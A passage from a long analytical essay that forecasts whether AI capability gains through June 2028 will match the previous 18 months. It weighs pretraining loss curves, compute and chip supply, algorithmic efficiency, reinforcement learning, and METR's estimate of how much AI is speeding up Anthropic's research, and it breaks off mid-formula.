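OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The effects of the first two could be temporary. Years of research may have reached a few models at once, and the company may have caught up on training scale after focusing on reinforcement learning. The research explanation fits press reports from December 2025, which described OpenAI fixing a troubled new pretraining method and starting on a bigger model using what it had learned.

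The timing is also consistent with a catch-up in scale. An earlier forum comment, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, predicted that training compute would keep growing on trend until 2026, when individual AI companies would get their first one-gigawatt data centre sites. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for each model, so outsiders can't separate the effect of scale from that of better methods.

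Scale accounts for much less of the progress at Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). He attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's quicker progress.

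Better methods are thus a likely cause, but they ordinarily improve far too slowly to produce such a bend. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total reduction of about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, scored the models on fairly easy benchmarks, and could not include companies' secret methods. A frontier company might well do several times better, but it would still need something unusual to reach the rates in the previous calculation.

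If AI's contribution to research is still growing, it could keep the pace fast after the backlog of research runs out. METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up at Anthropic, as thezvi reports, but that speed-up was measured on a capability index, which also reflects gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI gives AI a smaller role but says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. AI may have helped one company more than the other, or the companies may be dividing the credit differently.

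On balance the acceleration at OpenAI looks real but somewhat exaggerated, with one-off causes behind a good part of it.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan replied to OpenAI on 4 December with Anthropic's own losses. These are much lower than OpenAI's, but the companies use different test text and possibly different tokenizers, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

According to 机器之心, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus had a loss of 0.295 in February 2024. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, is at 0.237. Three unreleased models from August, September and November scored 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

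Loss therefore fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from then until the November model. The pace roughly doubled, a much smaller change than at OpenAI. The second rate is rough because it covers only seven months and compares a released model with an unreleased one. But Anthropic's curve is the best evidence that the speed-up isn't just an artifact of OpenAI's code sample. It also suggests that the sevenfold figure partly reflects how little OpenAI's base models had improved beforehand.

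### Matching the last 18 months

On METR's fit, the last 18 months contain about eight slow months and ten fast ones:

0.022 × 8/12 + 0.156 × 10/12 ≈ 0.145

Comparing individual models gives almost the same result. The loss fell by 0.144 from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's best base model in June 2025, to the unreleased model of November 2026. It fell by 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading products at the two dates.

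If loss kept falling at 0.156 a year, it would drop by 0.234 in the next 18 months. OpenAI could match the fall of the last 18 months at about 62% of its current pace, or between 60% and 67% across METR's range of 4 to 10 times for the speed-up. It could also match that fall by keeping its current pace for ten more months, until about October 2027, and then returning to the old one. If the old pace returned immediately, loss would fall by only 0.033, less than a quarter of the fall in the last 18 months.

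Anthropic has less room to slow down. If its models' loss fell evenly between February 2025 and April 2026, it dropped by about 0.049 over the last 18 months, and Anthropic would need about 77% of its recent pace to match that drop over the next 18 months.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. At the current pace, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to that range in two and a half to four months. If it fell by another 0.144 over the next 18 months, matching the last 18, it would reach 0.588, far below that range.

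A loss of 0.588 is possible only if the floor, E, is below that, and nobody knows the value of E. The table shows what the same fall, starting from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876, would mean for four assumed values of E.

| Assumed floor E | Share of removable loss that OpenAI removed in the last 18 months | Share that an equal fall would remove in the next 18 | Fall needed to remove the same share again |
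|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 20% | 0.120 |
| 0.3 | 25% | 33% | 0.108 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 0.089 |
| 0.6 | 52% | impossible | 0.069 |

An equal fall is impossible with a floor of 0.6, however good the research, and harder than last time, but not dramatically so, with a floor of 0.3. "Match" could also mean removing the same share of the removable loss, which under the scaling law takes the same multiplication of effective compute. By that standard, a fall of between 0.069 and 0.120 would be enough, which needs only 29% to 51% of the current pace. OpenAI leans towards this reading. It expects the loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while smaller falls bring larger leaps in intelligence.

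### From loss to skill

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. The published figures pair each model's loss with its score on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and show that the two are only loosely related.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
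| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is clearly the weaker model. Loss and capability are also only loosely related among recent models. Fable 5.1, for example, scores 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, though its loss barely changed.

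A rapid fall in loss can also raise the score less than one might expect. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of them a reasoning model, the score rose by 3.6 points for every 0.01 drop in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra it rose by only 1.9, even though that includes whatever reinforcement learning added. Two pairs of models can't establish a trend, but they don't support the idea that each drop in loss now raises the score more. 机器之心 cites METR's similar observation that the rise in the capability index sped up far less than the fall in OpenAI's loss. Slower gains from reinforcement learning could explain this, as could a shift towards code in the training data.

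Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much of the progress in open-weight reasoning models happens outside pretraining. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, ECI scores still rose over time at 52% of the pace of the best open-weight models (interval 35% to 75%). The result was the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on web text.

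Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models. If it does, the ECI would rise by about 10 points in the next 18 months even if base models stopped improving, compared with 18 to 21 points in the last 18. Better reinforcement learning alone would then not be enough to match that earlier rise, so pretraining would have to keep improving too, though not necessarily at its 2026 pace.

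## Computing power and better training methods as sources of progress

Developers can improve a model by using more computation to train it, or by finding methods that make the same computation more effective. Both inputs grew quickly during 2026. Whether models improve as much by June 2028 as they did in the last 18 months depends heavily on how long that growth can last.

### Effective compute

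Researchers often combine the two inputs into one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations a developer uses to train a model, and algorithmic efficiency is how much each operation contributes to the model's performance, relative to what an operation contributed at some starting date.

If physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency grows sixfold a year, then over 18 months physical compute grows by a factor of 2.5^1.5, or about 4, and efficiency by 6^1.5, or about 15. Their combined growth is (2.5 × 6)^1.5, or about 58-fold. At the end of the 18 months, a developer could train a model that, with the methods available at the start, would have needed about 58 times as much compute as the developer had then.

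Better methods supply about two-thirds of the growth in this example, measured on a logarithmic scale. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that they account for 60% to 80% of AI progress overall, so the assumed split is at least plausible. But fivefold annual growth in physical compute and threefold annual growth in efficiency would give the same total, 15-fold a year or 58-fold over 18 months. Both splits fit the same past growth, but they could lead to very different growth in the future. If physical compute stopped growing tomorrow, the sixfold efficiency trend would still deliver a 15-fold gain in 18 months, while the threefold trend would deliver only a fivefold gain.

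### Chips sold and operations per model

The 2.5-fold figure comes from chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 sharply increased demand for Nvidia's H100 chip. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Shipments of Google's chips, called TPUs, suggest that supply can still jump. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

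The capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold by mid-2026 with all those sold by mid-2025, and finds that their total raw speed grew 2.6-fold and their estimated capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. An agent typically adds a little new text to a very long record of what it has read and done, so a chip's capacity to run agents depends on the size and speed of its memory as well as how fast it does arithmetic. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight H200s, the older chips it replaces.

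The news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the total computing power of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. However, when Epoch AI checked its estimate on a real model, a GB300 handled only about half the predicted workload. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because moving from the GB300 to the Rubin generation should raise capacity per chip about 2.2-fold, compared with eightfold for the previous step.

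Epoch AI finds that the number of operations used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The largest training run it knew of by mid-2026 was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A company may have trained a larger model in secret, but publicly known training runs had stopped growing at the fivefold rate.

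A company divides its chips between serving customers, running experiments and training new models, so growth in chip sales doesn't show how much training runs have grown. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied around half of them for three months. Josh You thought such a run would have been "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, even though it owned or rented far more chips by then.

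The leading companies' compute can also grow faster than the world's if their share of it rises. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and their share has been rising. OpenAI's power capacity more than tripled, from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and that doesn't count any improvement in the chips. If the three companies went from a quarter of the world's compute to half of it while the total grew fourfold, their own compute would grow eightfold. They can make that gain in share only once, and Epoch AI warns that when the top labs hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the world makes chips.

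Chip supply does little to limit the size of a training run today, as a rough calculation shows. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of its peak, the site performs 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations a day. In three weeks it could match the computation used to train Grok 4, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about four days.

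### How much comes from better methods

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. 80,000 Hours' figures imply that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A model on the fivefold trend from GPT-4 would have used more than 10²⁷ by late 2026, at least ten times as many as these Claude models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

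Some of the year's other Claude models may have been larger. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading explanation for Claude Mythos Preview's unusually high scores is a much larger pretraining run. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites the model's price as evidence for this. It was about five times that of earlier models, which suggests the model was about five times the size. Both accounts could be right. If Anthropic's earlier models used only a few times 10²⁵ operations, a model several times larger would still be small by the standards of the fivefold trend, but could have been a big step for Anthropic.

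Outsiders have to estimate efficiency from test scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the statistical method behind the ECI. The method puts models on a single scale, so one can compare how many operations it took to train an older and a newer model with the same score. If a model from January 2025 needed 6 × 10²⁵ operations to reach a score of 140, and a model from January 2026 needed 10²⁵, efficiency rose sixfold in that year. These numbers are invented, but the researchers estimated a rise of about sixfold a year. The method builds the scale without assuming anything about how ability depends on compute, because such an assumption would partly determine the efficiency estimate.

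The estimate depends on accurate figures for training compute, which companies mostly keep secret. If analysts in the invented example had believed that the newer model used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, they would have measured a twofold gain instead of a sixfold one. Anthropic says that outsiders usually overestimate its training compute, so estimates of recent efficiency gains may be too low, at least where they include Claude models. Estimates can also be too high if a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one and analysts don't count the computation that went into the large one.

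*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower estimates. Epoch AI earlier found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold from the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Over 18 months, these rates give gains of five to eight times, compared with about 15 times at the sixfold rate.

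The estimates may differ partly because benchmark scores, unlike text prediction, reflect reinforcement learning. If so, the sixfold figure includes the unusually fast early gains from reasoning models, which may not continue.

The benefit of a new training method can also depend on the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a model design saves only 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Such a method looks like a pure gain in efficiency, but much of its benefit comes from training larger models. If runs stopped growing, some of the measured progress in methods would stop too. Anthropic's figures are mildly reassuring because they suggest that a company can keep finding large gains without making most of its runs enormous.

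Better methods depend on chips in another way, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, and mentions its use in experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write) and reinforcement learning. A shortage of chips would therefore slow the search for better methods as well as the training of larger models, so the two numbers multiplied in the formula for effective compute partly rise and fall together.

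### Was reinforcement learning a one-time catch-up?

Developers used very little computing power when they first trained models to reason. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about $1 million worth on reinforcement learning for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. Across the industry, reinforcement learning grew from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to more than half by October 2026.

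A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training compute can't multiply that share by 50 again. Suppose it makes this change over 18 months, while its total training compute grows fourfold a year, or eightfold over the whole period. The compute used for reinforcement learning then grows 400-fold, which is 8.6 doublings. Over the next 18 months the share can at most double, so if total compute keeps growing at the same rate, the compute used for reinforcement learning grows between eightfold and 16-fold, or three to four doublings. If each doubling adds about as much ability as the one before, reinforcement learning would contribute less than half as much as it did in the first 18 months.

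In early 2026 one forecaster used this argument to predict that METR's time horizon would grow more slowly that year and return to doubling every seven months by 2027. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still have left models with horizons about ten times as long as doubling every seven months would have. But from then on, 18 months would bring 2.6 doublings, fewer than the four or five needed to match the last 18 months.

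The slowdown had not begun by December 2026. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 80% horizon was also growing quickly. It rose from one hour for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, according to Todd, to about three hours at the frontier by September, which implies a doubling time of four to five months. Todd had named a six-hour horizon for Mythos as the result to watch for, since it would have meant six months of progress in two. The September horizon was only half as long, so the fast trend continued without clearly steepening.

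Epoch AI's index points to faster progress late in the year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. This raises the gain that models have to match to 26.5 points, the difference between Fable 5.2 and o3-pro, the leader in June 2025. The scores up to September and the trend line had suggested a gain of 18 to 21 points. To match the larger gain by June 2028, models would have to improve by nearly 18 points a year, faster than the established trend of 14. One score with an uncertainty of a few points doesn't establish a new trend, but both that score and the near-doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic are hard to reconcile with a slowdown that was supposed to have begun already.

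The argument about reinforcement learning could still be right, even though the forecast was wrong about total progress. Base models began improving much faster in 2026, around the time reinforcement learning was nearing the limit of how much its share could grow. Gains from pretraining may therefore have hidden a slowdown in gains from reinforcement learning.

Companies can also get more from reinforcement learning without giving it a larger share of their chips. They can write better practice tasks, reward the right behaviour more precisely, or start from a stronger base model that succeeds often enough to learn from its attempts. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments, and 80,000 Hours considers better environments a major source of recent progress. Chips that run agents better also help, because generating practice attempts is much the same work as serving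 users.

80,000 Hours argues that a new driver of progress has appeared every year or two, just as an older one was weakening, and that researchers find new drivers because they look for them. That would mean roughly one more driver in the next 18 months. But the record is short, and the increase in reinforcement learning's share can't give the same boost over the next 18 months as it did over the last 18. For progress to keep pace, something else has to make up the difference, and faster pretraining is the only candidate supported by data so far.

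### Paying for longer reasoning

Reasoning models also improve when they think for longer before answering. OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy on coding problems rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in thinking time, up to 100 times longer than normal. 80,000 Hours estimates that early reasoning models could usefully write about 10,000 tokens of reasoning, about 100 times as many as GPT-4o. The OpenAI agents that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 wrote more than 100 billion tokens, more than ten million times as many as those early reasoning models.

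Here too, early growth was easy because the starting point was so low. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 takes little computing power, but going from a million to 100 million for every user would overwhelm the world's data centers. 80,000 Hours suggests that using 100,000 times more thinking might give a model abilities that would otherwise arrive two years later. This is a loose extrapolation from research published in 2023. A factor of 100,000 is five tenfold increases, so each would be worth about five months of progress.

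If the capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would grow about tenfold in 18 months. If companies used all of that growth for longer thinking, and none for more users or requests, they would gain about five months of progress. Gaining 18 months of progress from longer thinking alone would take more than 5,000 times as much computation per request. Longer thinking can therefore add to progress in ordinary use, but it can't account for most of it.

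Demand for what models produce was already growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Todd noted that the price of computing, which had historically fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. Meanwhile, the price of any given level of performance keeps falling, by between ninefold and 900-fold a year depending on the level, Epoch AI estimates. So getting the most out of this year's best model remains expensive, even though last year's soon becomes cheap.

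A company with an important problem can spend a million dollars on a single answer, so shortages of computing power barely restrict the most valuable uses. Over the next 18 months, models may therefore continue to set records in mathematics and science while the typical user notices less improvement. As with reinforcement learning, the limit had not shown up in public scores by December 2026. It should appear first in prices and usage caps.

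### What could bind before June 2028

The chips already sold are the most certain part of the forecast. If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, all the chips sold so far amount to about 13 months of sales at the latest rate. Another 18 months of sales at that rate would raise the world's stock about 2.4-fold, and continued growth would raise it fourfold. So even if chipmakers did not increase output, developers would have far more computing power in June 2028 than in December 2026, provided data centers had enough space and electricity to run the chips.

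Manufacturing capacity is the tightest physical limit in the longer run. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* explains that AI grew so fast partly because a huge chip industry already existed and its factories could switch from other products to AI chips. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the leading AI chips. Once they take up most of the rest, production of AI chips can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories.

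When AI chips would need all of TSMC's advanced capacity depends on how quickly chip designs improve. The estimates here assume that sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year and that TSMC adds 20% to its advanced capacity each year. If better designs get 30% more computing from the same capacity each year, AI chips would need all of it in about 18 months (June 2028). 80,000 Hours adds another 30% a year from adapting chips to AI work, which would put the limit more than three years away. A shortage could therefore begin near the end of the next 18 months, but probably too late to affect most of the models that companies release by then. 80,000 Hours expects growth in computing power to slow after 2028, and thinks it could eventually fall to about 50% a year.

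Power and buildings take longer to arrange than chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for power at ten months. Over 18 months, these rates would give about six times the computing capacity from three and a half times the power. A developer needs several months to train and test a model, so a site has to be running by about the start of 2028 to affect models released by June. Large sites usually take more than a year to build, so most of the ones that matter are already under construction. Sites that have only been announced mainly affect what happens afterwards.

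80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if they keep selling at the current rate. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would take 40% or more. Supplying 4% looks manageable nationally, though it could overload some local grids. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running models, so companies can afford to pay two or three times the usual price.

Local opposition to data centers is most effective against projects that still need permits or a grid connection. It could delay some of the capacity due in 2028 and push other projects to places with less suitable power supplies. It has much less effect on sites with finished buildings and installed chips, so it threatens progress in 2029 more than in 2027.

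Money could run short sooner than land or electricity. New Carlisle alone has cost about $35 billion, and Epoch AI describes AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion. Spending has already turned cash flow negative at some of the companies paying for the expansion. They can cover the gap from savings and loans as long as lenders expect AI revenue to keep growing. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier AI companies' revenue is around $100 billion a year and has been growing at a rate of 5.5-fold a year so far in 2026.

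If revenue were lower than expected, companies would probably cancel unbuilt sites first and then cut chip orders. They would have little reason to switch off chips they had already paid for, so a financial shock in 2027 would look roughly like the case in which sales stop growing. A war over Taiwan would be worse because it could cut off the supply of new chips, though developers could still use the chips they had.

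The table compares several combinations over 18 months. It counts progress in doublings and is based on an assumed 58-fold growth in effective compute over the last 18 months.

| Assumptions for the next 18 months | Growth in effective compute | Doublings, compared with the last 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and efficiency keep growing at their recent rates | 58-fold | 100% |
| Chip sales stop growing; efficiency still rises sixfold a year | 35-fold | 87% |
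| Chip sales keep growing; efficiency rises threefold a year | 21-fold | 74% |
| Chip sales stop growing; efficiency rises threefold a year | 12-fold | 62% |

Halving the yearly gain in efficiency would reduce progress about twice as much as freezing chip sales, even though a freeze is already an extreme assumption. Efficiency is the weakest part of the forecast and also the part outsiders measure least accurately. If it has in fact been tripling every year, it grew less over the last 18 months than the table assumes, and continued tripling would be enough to match that growth. If the rate actually fell, efficiency would grow less over the next 18 months than it did over the last. Whether the rate falls depends on how fast researchers find new methods and, increasingly, on how much of that work AI does for them.

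## How far AI now speeds up its own development

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Their assessment, published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside evidence on the subject, although readers can check only a small part of it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

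### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR's estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring AI's effect on research. According to a summary reproduced by thezvi, the data METR received included test scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

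METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cuts included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could only tell readers that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

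METR was not fully independent of Anthropic. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, and one team member had declined a job offer from the company. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. The direction of any bias is unclear. Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public and may welcome a story of rapid progress, but a doubling of pace also triggers commitments in its own safety policy. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the result more credible. Some disagreement within the team remained at the end, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

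### The index figure of 1.9

The main evidence here comes from the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a forum commenter who redrew METR's graph, gives the new rate as about 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15.

Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR also repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks, and with certain models left out. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, with most near two, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*,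 the written version of an 80,000 Hours podcast episode.

The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, a limitation that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is only a correction in the index. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so that a comparison with rivals hides real progress. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it, which mildly supports the second explanation.

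Other errors could push the estimate either way. It is too high if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, because ordinary growth would then look fast by comparison. It is also a poor guide to work that a program can't grade, where progress may have been slower. But the estimate could be too low, because METR saw signs that the speed-up was still increasing, and the index can miss gains that matter in practice. Scores on mathematics tests, for example, are not rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the index is least precise for the newest models, on which the comparison depends.

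Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the same level. It is met when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In April the company said it was "well short of" a doubling. In August it said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, just under two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, a filing for Anthropic's share sale then stated that the company had crossed it.

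### A single jump or a late start

The philosopher Toby Ord, however, attributes part of the rise in the same graph to a one-off jump from the much larger training run behind Claude Mythos Preview. If the line includes a jump at that point, the rest of it is only about 1.4 times as steep as before.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic did not redact. This is a fair answer, but it means outsiders cannot examine the main reason. dprkay points out that Ord's account may still hold despite METR's confidence that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR could mean only that Anthropic's training compute did not start doubling faster, which would not rule out one unusually large run.

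dprkay fitted a jump and a change of slope together. After the jump, the line was still 1.63 times as steep as before, or 1.69 times if the change of slope started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview was ready. So a jump can explain part of the rise without removing the speed-up. dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached two only recently, though the error bars are wide enough that a single straight line remains possible.

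*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a long-running forum thread, raises a different objection. Anthropic's recent speedup could come from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than coding agents, as OpenAI's did a year earlier. OpenAI's best scores on the public ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace also doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents in 2024 were too weak, so they may not explain Anthropic's either.

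This explanation fits the public index well. It explains less well why pretraining loss also began falling faster at both companies in 2026, because reinforcement learning doesn't affect that loss. Even if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace wouldn't necessarily fall, since OpenAI's faster growth after 2024 continued in roughly a straight line. A late start would mainly remove a reason to expect Anthropic to speed up again.

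### The pace that a match requires

The previous window contains about four months at Anthropic's old pace and 14 months at the new one. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, the gain was

4 + 14 × 1.9 ≈ 31

To gain as much in the next 18 months as in the last 18, Anthropic has to average about 1.7 times the old pace (31/18). That is about 10% below its current pace, the same margin that the earlier formula gives for a single change of slope.

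This would change if part of the last 18 months' gain came from a one-off jump, because that part may not happen again. The table shows what each reading implies for the next 18 months if the current rate of improvement continues and there is no new jump. In each case, the gain of the last 18 months equals 31 months of progress at the old pace.

| Reading of the last 18 months | Current slope, relative to the old one | Gain in the next 18 months, in old-pace months | Compared with the last 18 months |
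|---|---|---|---|
| Steady speed-up since October 2025 (METR) | 1.9 | 34 | 112% |
| Jump and a steeper slope (dprkay) | 1.63 | 29 | 96% |
| Jump and a slightly steeper slope (Ord) | 1.4 | 25 | 82% |

Even on Ord's reading, Anthropic comes within a fifth of matching the last 18 months' improvement without another large training run. Another such run could close the gap, and the compute for it will probably exist.

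### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be roughly 1.2 times the old level.

The public version leaves out most of the reasoning behind the 80%. In the part that remains, METR first sets aside training compute, then considers other explanations, such as faster hiring, new data or a research breakthrough. Rodriguez explains that these could have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. By Anthropic's own figures, the share of the company's research work that Claude does from start to finish, with people supervising, rose from almost none early in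 2026 to about a quarter by August.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers need time to learn how to use a new model well, and their discoveries need more time to reach the next model, so tools that arrived in October 2025 can't have done much for models that finished training that autumn. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers don't all credit AI either. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

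Staff surveys give far larger numbers. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees using the best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, they gave half that figure for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is different from a whole company's. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, responding to another such survey, asked exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

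People can also be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, attributes part of that slowdown to inexperience with the tools, which is no longer a problem at Anthropic. But the experiment still shows that people's impressions of their own speed are unreliable.

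Kwa tries to do better by starting from code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa uses a standard economic formula for output that depends on two kinds of work:

U = M^b

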